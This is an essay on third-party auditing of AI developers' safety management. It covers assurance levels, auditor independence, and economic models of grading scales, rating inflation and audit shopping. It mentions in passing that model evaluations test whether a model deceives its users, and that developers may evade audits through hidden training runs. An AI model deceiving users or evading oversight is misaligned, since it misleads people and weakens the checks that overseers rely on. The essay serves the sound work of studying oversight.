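# Rating scales and auditor independence in third-party audits of AI safety management

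## What a safety management audit examines and reports

In a third-party audit of AI safety management, an outside body with access to non-public information compares the claims and practices of an AI developer (the auditee) with stated criteria and reports its findings. Outside bodies have checked banks, airlines and food producers for decades, but are only starting to check AI developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They described a growing but uneven field of voluntary outside tests and reviews, mostly under confidential contracts. They want more audits, and the lead author, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded a nonprofit to argue for them, according to Fortune's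 *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

The audit examines the developer's safety management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to identify, assess, reduce and monitor the risks of its AI systems. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a two-stage procedure at the core of this system. Staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The system also includes much beyond these two stages. Anthropic's July 2026 overview of its commitments lists its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework under risk assessment and mitigation.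 A separate Anthropic document lists its ways of identifying risks, including misuse scenarios, expert consultations, outside evaluations and research on emerging dangers. Other controls are familiar to any large organisation and determine who may open the model files, what is logged, who can stop a release, and how problems are reported to the board.

An auditor can ask whether these things exist, whether staff follow them, and whether they are good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) deals with the second question, whether a company follows its own framework. A company could do that perfectly with a framework that demands little. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulation contains few substantive standards and mostly requires companies to have some kind of policy. Adequacy is therefore the hardest of the three to audit, because the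 auditor has to find a standard elsewhere.

### Model tests and internal audit

Most outside work on frontier AI so far has been model evaluation, in which testers measure what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. These tests supply evidence for an audit, but a model's result, even a correct one, does not carry over to the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for assuming that it does, and they describe several forms of the mistake. A developer may control its flagship product well but run a riskier internal research model with few restrictions. It may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so that the same model behaves differently. It may guard its public interface carefully but leave the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, within reach of a thief,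 who could then run the model without any safeguards.

A serious audit of safety management needs to check models, the technical systems around them, and governance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare these three kinds of check in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They judge that model checks give the most direct signal about dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest. Governance checks cost less and stay valid longer, but they do not directly constrain any technical system.

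Gomez and colleagues discuss internal audit, an established function in large companies that examines governance, risk management and controls and reports to the board. Internal auditors should have unrestricted access, which allows deeper and more continuous work than most outsiders can do. A company can also hire an outside firm to do this work. But the board is the client, and Brundage and colleagues do not regard internal audit alone as independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. A third-party auditor can still use the internal auditors' papers as evidence.

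### From a claim to a published result

A full audit would take months and cover the whole company, but a smaller review shows most of the same steps. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The section set out Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development.

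METR started from the company's own argument. In a wider audit, the criteria could also come from law, technical standards or industry practice, although Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set detailed enough for frontier AI. METR then examined evidence, including material carried over from its previous review, which covered a different report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this material as a copy of the earlier report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions about it. METR tried to mark where this non-public material informed its conclusions.

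METR then wrote a review and, in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report, an updated version. It published both, with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two reviews. METR said it would publish again if the final public report departed from the expected changes in ways that mattered to its opinions. Publishing the original review is useful because it lets readers see how much the verdict changed.

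For a full audit, Brundage and colleagues want the company to have a controlled opportunity to correct factual errors in the draft report, with its objections recorded. The report should state the scope and any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The board would receive the full text, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Their list does not include an overall grade or a scale for ranking individual findings.

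### Three scales

Those omissions matter because readers easily confuse one kind of rating with another. A severity rating applies to a single finding. An out-of-date organisation chart is a small fault compared with releasing a model without the safety approval that company policy requires. Auditors of financial controls use fixed terms for different levels of severity: deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness.

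The auditor may report the audited company's overall performance as a pass or fail, or as a banded rating that places the company in one of several ordered classes, such as A to E. Whoever writes the rating rules must decide how to combine the findings, including whether one severe fault should lower an otherwise good result.

An audit's assurance level is the degree of confidence that its conclusions warrant, whether favorable or unfavorable, given the depth of the work and the auditor's access. Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

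| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements by the company | No glaring faults in the system examined, provided that the company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
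| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of model internals, decision records, incident information, staff interviews | Direct evidence supports the company's claims in the areas sampled | Faults outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any process | The conclusion is very likely true of the company as a whole | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
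| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company exploits every chance to cheat | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most important one for the next few years. An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, compares release records with the written policy, asks staff how decisions are really made, and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more; AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several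 million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, but only with further investment at each level. They are advocates of these audits, and their forecasts for the upper levels are rather optimistic.

The levels also differ in coverage and auditor independence, as well as in confidence. Coverage grows with depth, from one system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3, so favourable conclusions at different levels may concern different things. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the auditee pay the auditor, so an auditee that pays its auditor directly cannot obtain an AAL-3 audit, however much access it grants.

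A high assurance level does not mean that a company's safeguards are good. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that safeguards are "very poor". Their own examples are mostly favourable because they expect auditees to fix problems before publication. That expectation is sensible, but it makes "AAL-3" easier to mistake for a sign of good safeguards.

In a hypothetical case, auditors spend two years inside one developer, with access to every release record, and discover that managers skipped the required safety approval for three of eleven models. They give the developer a D at AAL-3. A second developer has a three-week audit of one product. Its documents are in order, its staff describe a careful approval process, and the auditors find nothing wrong, so it receives an A at AAL-1. A customer who sees only the grades will choose the second developer,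 but its managers may skip approvals just as often, since an AAL-1 audit cannot detect a gap between documents and practice.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers follow their approval process, that a shallow audit catches 20% of those that don't and a deep audit catches 90%, and that neither raises false alarms. After a clean shallow audit, the chance that a developer follows its process rises from 50% to only about 56% (0.5 divided by 0.9). After a clean deep audit, it rises to about 91% (0.5 divided by 0.55). Because neither audit raises false alarms, a violation found by the shallow audit is as certain as one found by the deep audit. A low assurance level should therefore make a reader discount a clean result far more than a reported violation.

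### Five questions about independence

An in-depth audit is of little use if the auditor has reasons to overlook problems or soften the report. Auditor independence covers at least five separate matters, and an auditor can do well on one and badly on another.

Brundage and colleagues point to recurring problems in industries where companies choose their own auditors, and want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable one. The choice can also lie outside management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps select the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, though The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that it had not done so.

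Brundage and colleagues think audit contracts should forbid payment that depends on the findings. They add that this is not enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Money from insurers, a regulator's pool or an industry levy would weaken this incentive, but they found little evidence on how well such arrangements perform and recommended none in particular. Anthropic plans to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer. It will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, whereas METR would use its own funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026).

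Even an unpaid auditor is in a weak position if the company sets the scope of the audit and restricts access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who depend on a developer's goodwill to see its next model may avoid findings that would put that goodwill at risk, even when no money changes hands.

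An auditee with a veto over publication can suppress a bad result, and one with a broad right to redact can do nearly the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) describes terms that let METR publish without Anthropic's consent. Under these terms, Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that the cuts go too far.

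Auditors may also own shares in the auditee, sell it consulting services, hope for a job there or have recently left one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and would require waiting periods for people who move between auditor and auditee. They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which may be too strict for a field with so few clients.

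Anyone who designs or relies on these audits therefore needs to know whether a banded rating is more useful than a pass/fail result, and how far a reader can trust either when the auditee chooses or pays the auditor.

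## What formal models say about pass/fail and banded results

An auditor who has scored a developer at 73 out of 100 can publish the 73, a band such as B, or only the word "pass". Economists have found several reasons to publish less than the exact score, mostly by studying certifiers, which test sellers' products and choose how much to reveal to buyers. In an AI audit, the seller is the developer, the buyers are its customers, insurers and regulators, and product quality is how well the developer manages safety. The best scale depends heavily on what the certifier wants and on whether sellers can decline to be certified.

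### When the certifier wants profit

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a single certifier that charges sellers and maximises its profit. Sellers know their quality, buyers don't, and the certifier can find it out. In a class of such markets, the certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain in *Coarse Grades* (2014), a draft of their 2018 article, that this standard is so low that all but the very worst sellers pass. Each seller pays because buyers would otherwise assume it was one of the worst.

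Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay a seller its expected quality. If a certificate means only "better than the very worst", buyers will pay about 50 to a certified seller and about 0 to an uncertified one. Sellers of quality 5 and quality 95 will therefore both pay a fee of almost 50 to be certified. A certifier that published exact scores would do best with a fee of 25, which only the upper half of sellers would pay, and would earn a quarter as much. The more profitable certificate therefore goes to nearly every seller and gives buyers almost no information about quality.

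This is a good reason not to let a dominant auditor, paid by its auditees, set its own pass mark. But the high fee depends on buyers assuming the worst of any developer without a certificate, which they are unlikely to do while hardly any frontier developer has had a full audit. A law that made the certificate a condition of sale could put the same pressure on developers.

The result is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, although it also makes rating shopping possible. In *Imperfect Certification*, Gu replaced the perfect test with one that better products are more likely, but not certain, to pass, and found that buyers may then ignore a monopoly certifier completely. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose its quality. They found that a certifier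 raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed, and that the certifier can achieve its best outcome with rules ranging from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure.

In the model of *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the certifier's earnings also rise with the noise in its ratings, up to a ceiling, and noisier certification can spread more widely. Wide take-up of an AI safety certificate would therefore be poor evidence that the certificate is informative.

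### When developers can stay away

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's own model, the certifier could be a nonprofit and wants only to reduce the public's error about quality. Sellers know their quality and cannot change it, and the certifier measures it perfectly. Applying is voluntary, and each application takes the seller a fixed amount of time and trouble. Under these assumptions, Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact scores for every applicant are never the most informative result. The best scheme is either pass/fail or "honors" grading, which has one broad pass class and exact scores above it.

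In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly. The table uses a quality scale of 0 to 100 and sets the cost of applying at 40 points of perceived quality. The last column gives the root-mean-square error of the public's estimates of quality.

| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Public's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 29 points |
| Exact score | Developers above 80 | 21 points |
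| Pass/fail, with the line at 50 | Developers above 50 | 14 points |
| Pass from 40, exact score from 80 | Developers above 40 | 10 points |

A developer that scores 70 will not pay 40 points for an audit that reveals its exact score, because that would leave it with 30, while developers that don't apply average 40. Under pass/fail it does apply, because developers that pass average 75, which leaves it with 35 after the fee, while those that don't apply average only 25. The public learns less about each developer at the top but much more about those in the middle.

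But a cost of 40 points is very high. In this example, exact scores beat pass/fail once the cost falls below about 31, and the best honors scheme approaches exact scoring as the cost approaches zero. The audit fees that Brundage and colleagues estimated are small for a frontier developer. Staff time and fear of exposing trade secrets are more likely to deter a developer from being audited, and nobody has expressed either in points of reputation.

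This argument for coarse results does not apply when audits are compulsory, because developers cannot opt out. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found a matching pattern in environmental labels from OECD countries. Only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all 5 mandatory labels did. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen add that governments may find it easier to mandate labels where quality is easy to measure. The quality of safety management is hard to measure.

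Two other features of the model fit AI badly. The certifier grades a single measure of quality, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen say their model is not appropriate where failure on one attribute, such as containing a hazardous chemical, is enough to fail a product. An audit with a floor rule is such a case. The model also assumes that buyers judge non-applicants as an anonymous group, but there are only five or six frontier developers, so everyone knows which ones did not apply and already has some opinion of them.

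Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that several letter grades are sometimes the most informative scheme if buyers already expect more of some sellers than of others. A pass/fail scheme has to suit all sellers with a single threshold. But a middling grade may help a company with a poor reputation and be worthless to one with a good reputation, which will apply only if a higher grade exists.

Developers may not know how they will score, because they can know about their own lapses without knowing how severely an auditor will judge them. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) study a seller who is initially uninformed and chooses a costly test and whether to disclose the result. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers make these choices, and that a social planner would set a higher standard. If this is right, the popularity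 of pass/fail certificates in a voluntary market would be little evidence of whether they serve the public.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, also assume that sellers don't know their own quality, which may be high, low or "abysmal". Nobody can sell a product without a certificate. Demanding certifiers pass only high quality, lenient ones pass anything that is not abysmal, and multi-tier certifiers report which level they found. Sellers dislike public rejections, so demanding certifiers keep them secret, and a rejected seller can then go to a lenient certifier. Buyers know this, so they read a lenient certificate as a sign of an earlier rejection. This stigma pushes more sellers to try a demanding certifier first.

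A multi-tier certificate spares sellers the delay of a second application. In the model, it prevails more often when fine grading costs little, when sellers are in a hurry, and when being told apart benefits them on average. Suppose half of developers are high quality and half are low quality. A developer known to be high quality gets 100, one known to be low quality gets 60, and one known only to be acceptable gets 90. A banded rating is worth 80 on average and a pass is worth 90, so developers will prefer pass/fail. If some large customers bought only from the top band and raised its value to 150, the banded rating would be worth 105 on average and developers would prefer it. Farhi and colleagues cite bond ratings as an example, since many public pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade securities.

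Frontier developers are in a hurry. Their choice between pass/fail and banded results probably depends on whether governments and large customers start to demand more than a pass. If the law sets the scale, developers can influence it only by lobbying.

### What each scale does to effort

Anyone who orders an audit of AI safety management presumably wants developers to improve, so a rating scale should also be judged by how much effort it encourages. Farhi and colleagues extend their model to sellers who can invest in quality. Sellers invest more when they aim for the demanding certificate, because with a lenient one they earn the same for high and low quality. In the model, investment raises the chance of high rather than low quality but doesn't change the chance of an abysmal product. This is a serious limitation for AI, since the risk of catastrophic failure is the main reason to have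 these audits.

In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) model students who choose how hard to work, receive partly random scores, and care mainly about their rank in class. These students often work harder for coarse grades than for exact marks. For example, a strong student might score 75 without studying and 90 if she studies, while a weak student scores 50. With exact marks, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to study. If every score from 40 to 84 earns a B, she has to study to get a higher grade than the weak student.

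*Grading Exams* finds that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme with fixed grade lines is always coarse and awards fewer A's than there are top students. Developers may well care about rank when customers compare them. But with only a handful of companies, keeping A's scarce could mean denying an A to one that manages its risks very well, and readers would then underrate it. Dubey and Geanakoplos also prove that fixed lines beat grading on a curve if scores are independent. Scores would not be independent if an auditor were unusually strict with everyone in one year.

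Coarse results can also raise effort among producers that don't care about rank. If each producer chooses its quality at a private cost and the certifier wants to raise that quality, simple rules such as pass/fail are optimal under standard assumptions. A producer that would otherwise stop just below the pass mark must do more to distinguish itself from those that fail, whereas an exact score would give it some credit for stopping there.

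By contrast, *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) shows that full disclosure produces the most effort from a single agent whose pay depends on what the market infers about its ability. With several agents, rating each one separately on its own output produces more effort than showing the market everyone's output. The case for coarse grades as an incentive therefore depends on particular assumptions about what agents know and want.

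If the pass line is 60 and three developers score 30, 58 and 75, the first is 30 points from a pass, the second is 2 points away, and the third gains nothing more by improving. With five 20-point bands instead, the developer at 30 is only 10 points from the next band, the one at 58 is still 2 points away, and the one at 75 needs 5 more. Bands seem to give everyone a reachable target.

But they also make each target worth less. If a pass is worth 100 and each step up a band is worth 25, moving from bottom to top is worth 100 on either scale, and the outcome depends on the cost of improvement. In the table, "rising cost" means an improvement of n points costs n²/5, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive, and "flat cost" means every point costs 3.

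| Starting score | Pass/fail, rising cost | Five bands, rising cost | Pass/fail, flat cost | Five bands, flat cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Stays at 30 | Reaches 40 | Reaches 60 | Stays at 30 |
| 58 | Reaches 60 | Reaches 60 | Reaches 60 | Reaches 60 |
| 75 | Stays at 75 | Reaches 80 | Stays at 75 | Reaches 80 |

With rising costs, the weakest developer would have to spend 180 for a pass worth 100, so it gives up, but it will spend 20 to gain a single band worth 25. With flat costs, it will spend 90 on the pass but won't spend 30 on a band worth 25, so pass/fail produces far more improvement in the company that most needs it. Bands help the developer at 75 in both cases.

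Rising costs seem more realistic for AI safety management, since writing down an approval process is much cheaper than protecting model weights from a skilled thief. That favours bands, but only if customers and regulators treat a D better than an E. If they refuse to deal with anyone below 60, the lower bands are worth nothing and the developer at 30 effectively faces a pass/fail test.

The developer at 75 could slide to 60 without consequence under either scale, because 60 is both the pass mark and the bottom of its band. A developer at 95 could slide to 60 without consequence under pass/fail, but only to 80 under bands.

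Measurement error changes these incentives. If audit scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer at 58 has a 34% chance of passing. Improving by 2 points raises that only to 50%, and the developer would need a true score of about 68 to have a 95% chance. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) analyses effort under a noisy pass standard and finds that agents above some level of ability make a high effort, while those below it make little or none. A more precise test leads some of the weaker agents to make a high effort.

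### How often each scale misplaces a developer

Suppose again that true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that the audit adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation, σ, of 5 points. A cut-off misplaces an auditee when it falls between the true score and the measured one. If the error is 7 points in either direction, a given cut-off falls between the two scores 7 times in 100, because true scores are spread evenly over 100 points. The share of auditees that one cut-off misplaces is therefore the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, divided by 100.

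For a normal error, that average is twice the integral of x times the normal density, from zero to infinity. The density is exp(−x²/2σ²) divided by σ√(2π), and the integral of x·exp(−x²/2σ²) over that range is σ². Hence:

average size of error = 2σ² / (σ√(2π)) = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

With σ at 5, the average size of the error is 4 points, so a single cut-off puts about 4 auditees in 100 on the wrong side. Five bands have four cut-offs, so about 16 in 100 end up in the wrong band. Almost all of these land in the neighbouring band, because an error must exceed 20 points to cross two cut-offs, and fewer than one audit in 10,000 has an error that large.

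Whether 16 small mistakes are worse than 4 large ones depends on their consequences. With the rewards used above, a wrong pass/fail verdict misstates a developer's standing by 100 and a one-band error by 25, so the total misstatement per 100 auditees is 400 on either scale (4 × 100 or 16 × 25). If harm grows with the square of the misstatement, the pass/fail errors cause four times as much harm in total as the band errors. But banded results are four times as expensive if each mistake leads to an appeal and all appeals cost the same.

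However, one of the four band cut-offs is still at 60. If a law or contract depends on that cut-off, the banded rating will reverse as many decisions as pass/fail, about 4 in 100. Bands make these errors less serious only where readers treat the classes on either side of the cut-off as only slightly different.

Five bands misplace more auditees than a pass/fail result does, but they are more informative. A reader who uses only a pass/fail result to make the best possible guess at a developer's true score will typically be wrong by about 16 points (root mean square). The error falls to about 7 points with five bands and to 5 with the measured score itself. Ten bands would reduce it only to about 6 points and would misplace about 36 auditees in 100, so there is little reason to use many more than five.

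An error of 5 points may be optimistic for an audit that must judge whether safeguards are good enough. With an error of 15 points, each cut-off well inside the range would misplace about 12 in 100 auditees, and the auditor should use fewer bands or publish a range. More auditees are also misplaced when true scores crowd near a cut-off. If a quarter of auditees had true scores between 55 and 65 and the rest were spread evenly elsewhere, a pass line at 60 would misplace about 9 in 100 auditees, even with an error of 5 points.

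Because there are so few frontier developers, these error rates also lead to disputes over individual ratings. If an auditor rates six developers a year under the original assumptions and the errors are independent, it will misplace at least one of them in about 22% of years with a single pass line and about 65% of years with five bands. A banded scheme therefore needs a good correction procedure from the start.

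Auditors can also choose whether to err toward passing or failing. Under TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022), the testing company normally compares the measured result with the limit and reports a pass or fail without allowing for measurement uncertainty. The alternative is a guard band, a safety margin between the limit and the result needed to pass. Quality Magazine, a trade publication, notes that makers of safety-critical components may demand a guard band.

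In the example, with a pass line at 60, about 2 auditees in 100 wrongly pass and another 2 wrongly fail. Requiring a measured score of 68 cuts wrongful passes to about 1 in 1,000 but raises wrongful failures to about 8 in 100. That may be sensible where a wrongful pass could allow a dangerous release. With a banded rating, the auditor can raise only the cut-off that decides whether a release may go ahead.

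## What formal models say about who chooses and pays the auditor

The error rates above rest on the assumptions that the auditor reports what it measures and that the developer commissions only one audit and publishes it. Both assumptions are doubtful when the developer chooses or pays the auditor, even if nobody commits fraud. An audit of safety management involves many judgements, such as whether a missing approval is a clerical lapse or a breakdown of the process, and an auditor that hopes for more work can settle the unclear ones in the developer's favour. The developer can also look for an auditor with lenient methods, or commission several audits and publish only the most favourable.

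### What a pass is worth

Suppose that half of developers have adequate safety management, and that a sound auditor passes 95% of the adequate developers and, because it misses some faults, 10% of the inadequate ones. Of 1,000 developers, 475 adequate and 50 inadequate ones would pass, so a developer that passes has a 475/525, or about 90%, chance of being adequate.

A lenient auditor passes 40% of the inadequate developers. The sound auditor finds disqualifying faults in 90% of inadequate developers, and the lenient one only has to explain away a third of those cases to reach 40% (10% + 30%). With the lenient auditor, 475 adequate and 200 inadequate developers pass, so a developer that passes has a 475/675, or 70%, chance of being adequate.

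In the third case every auditor is sound, but the developer can hire three and publish the best result. If the auditors' errors are independent, an inadequate developer fails all three audits with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so it gets at least one pass 27.1% of the time. An adequate developer almost always gets at least one pass.

| Arrangement | Adequate developers that pass (of 500) | Inadequate developers that pass (of 500) | Chance that a pass is right |
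|---|---|---|---|
| One sound auditor | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| Best of three sound auditors | 500 | 136 | 79% |
| One lenient auditor | 475 | 200 | 70% |
| Best of three lenient auditors | 500 | 392 | 56% |

The last figure is barely better than the 50% that a reader would have assumed without an audit. But a fail is still informative when the auditor is lenient, much as a violation found by a shallow audit is. The chance that a developer is inadequate is 95% (450/475) after a fail from the sound auditor and 92% (300/325) after one from the lenient auditor.

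### Future fees

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, traced the pressure on auditors to the income they expect from a client in later years. An auditor spends a lot in the first year learning how a client works, and a client that switches has to go through this again with a new auditor. The incumbent can therefore charge more than each later audit costs it, but it loses this surplus if the client leaves. This gives the client bargaining power, even when the fee is fixed regardless of the result.

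An auditor that hides a fault to keep one client risks losing its others if the truth comes out. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because they have more surplus from other clients to lose if they are caught cheating.

A simple version of this argument assumes that all clients are equally valuable, that reporting a fault always loses the client, and that exposure of a cover-up loses all of them. An auditor with n clients then gains from hiding a fault whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in n. A 1% chance is enough to keep an auditor with 100 clients honest, but an auditor with five needs a 20% chance. An auditor that specialises in frontier developers can't have many more than five clients.

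A large accounting or consulting firm has a much bigger bond, provided that its clients in other industries would leave over a bad AI audit. But even at a large firm, the partner in charge may depend on a single client. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron failed, and it collapsed soon afterwards. The prospect of losing the whole firm had not been enough to deter bad auditing.

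### When reputation restrains a rater

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, work out when a rating agency will tell the truth. The agency gets an imperfect private signal of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and since nobody buys a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If it has called an investment good against its own signal and the investment defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating when:

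fee > (accuracy of the signal) × (chance that a bad investment defaults) × (future profit lost)

Suppose that an auditor's judgement is right 90% of the time and that an inadequate developer has a 5% chance of a serious public failure. An auditor that passes a developer it judges inadequate then has a 4.5% chance of being exposed. If a favourable report brings in $1 million of profit, the auditor stays honest only if exposure would cost it more than about $22 million. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, the required loss rises to $1.1 billion, which is more than any specialist AI auditor could lose. Reputation therefore restrains auditors least where failures are rare and catastrophic. Back-checks, in which a second party repeats part of an audit, could expose false passes before a disaster. If they covered one audit in five and caught 80% of false passes, the required loss would fall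 to about $6 million.

Even this may overstate how well reputation keeps auditors honest. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can tell a dishonest rating from an honest mistake, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". After an AI accident, an auditor could usually say that its access was limited or that the developer had changed the system since the audit.

In the model, an agency can also profit from inflating ratings only if some investors are trusting, meaning they take ratings at face value. Sophisticated investors see through an agency that always reports "good". Trusting investors need not be foolish. Bolton and colleagues mention fund managers whose pay hardly depends on returns, and rules that let managers buy only highly rated assets. In AI, a procurement rule that requires only a certificate would have the same effect, since the official who files it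 has little reason to ask how the auditor reached its verdict.

Rating agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely. They also inflate more for large or repeat clients, and every frontier developer would be both. A more accurate test could increase or reduce inflation, because it makes exposure more likely but also raises what trusting buyers will pay for a good rating.

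### Shopping among honest auditors

Issuers have paid for credit ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone does not explain why ratings became inflated only in the 2000s. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that the growing complexity of the assets triggered the inflation. In their model, agencies give unbiased estimates, which are nearly the same when an asset is simple, so the issuer gains nothing by shopping for a higher one. As assets become more complex, the estimates diverge, and an issuer that publishes only the highest overstates the asset's value even when every agency is unbiased.

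If three auditors make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, a developer that picks the highest of their scores gets one that is on average about 0.85σ above the truth. The excess is about 4 points when σ is 5 and 13 points when σ is 15, the two values used in the previous section. Without a detailed common standard, honest AI auditors may well disagree by a lot. If they all used the same methods and missed the same faults, the developer would gain nothing by shopping around, but a second opinion would also be worth little.

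Shopping is also cheapest where audits are shallow. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, three audits at the lowest assurance level would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, a small expense for a frontier developer. A developer is unlikely to commission three deeper audits that each take years.

More competition between auditors can make this worse. Bolton and colleagues find that two truthful rating agencies serve the market worse than one truthful agency, because the issuer has more chances to withhold a bad rating and sell to trusting investors. But two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. In the model, the market does best when a rule forces the issuer to buy ratings from both agencies.

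In the Bayesian example, a reader's estimate depends heavily on whether all the results are published. Each pass from a sound auditor multiplies the odds of adequacy by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), and each fail divides them by 18 (90% divided by 5%). Starting from even odds, three passes put the chance of adequacy above 99%, two passes and a fail put it at 83%, and one pass and two fails put it at 3%. A developer with one pass and two fails can show just the genuine certificate from the pass, and a reader who assumes it was the only audit will put the chance at 90%.

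A duty to publish every result doesn't cover informal shopping, in which a developer asks auditors how they would treat its case and hires the one whose answer it likes best. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a regulator may have to check for this.

They also analyse a kind of shopping that works even when the rating agency is accurate and truthful. After a bad rating, the issuer splits the investment into a safer and a riskier part, improves the safer part just enough to earn a good rating, and sells that part. An AI developer could do something similar by submitting one well-controlled product for audit and leaving its riskier internal models out of scope.

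### The case for letting the seller pay

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, favour having the audited side order and pay for certification. They compare two markets that differ only in whether the seller or the buyer can do so. In both, the seller knows whether its product is good or bad, the buyer doesn't, and the certifier always tells the truth.

When the seller pays, only sellers of good products buy certificates, so the buyer knows that any product without one is bad. When the buyer pays, the buyer uses certification to check the product. Some sellers of bad products ask a high price and hope that the buyer won't check, and the buyer checks only some of the time. The certifier earns most when buyers are most uncertain, so it sets its price to keep them close to a 50:50 guess about quality. Society and the certifier both do better when the seller pays,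 even if sellers of good products can secretly switch to making bad ones.

Much of this depends on the assumption that the certifier is honest. Stahl and Strausz set capture aside, though they regard it as a primary concern, and say that switching to buyer payment would make sense only if capture were significantly worse under seller payment. They point out that a seller with a bad product would like to bribe the certifier no matter who pays its fee, and a buyer might want to bribe it in the opposite direction. Their best practical example is the testing of car parts, which suppliers rather than car makers request in about 80% of cases. The certifier has good reason to be honest there because a part that fails on the road exposes a false test. But a weak safety management system may not cause a visible failure for years.

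The result is also limited to voluntary certification. Once a law compels every developer to have an audit, nobody can learn anything from a developer's decision to get one. Buyer payment can also be better if a subsidy brings the price below cost. Stiftung Warentest, a German product tester with state support, sells its results to consumers. It used to get test items from manufacturers, but it now buys them from shops because it found that manufacturers had manipulated the items. An AI auditor can't buy a safety management system from a shop, so it will need the developer's cooperation whoever pays.

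Stahl and Strausz also qualify Lizzeri's finding that a profit-seeking certifier reveals almost nothing. They show that if certification costs nothing to carry out and an honest certifier's fee can vary with the certificate it awards, it can earn the most by revealing quality fully. But the certifier then earns more for a better result, which is the incentive that corrupts the rating agency in *The Credit Ratings Game*, so this fee schedule is risky if the certifier might be dishonest.

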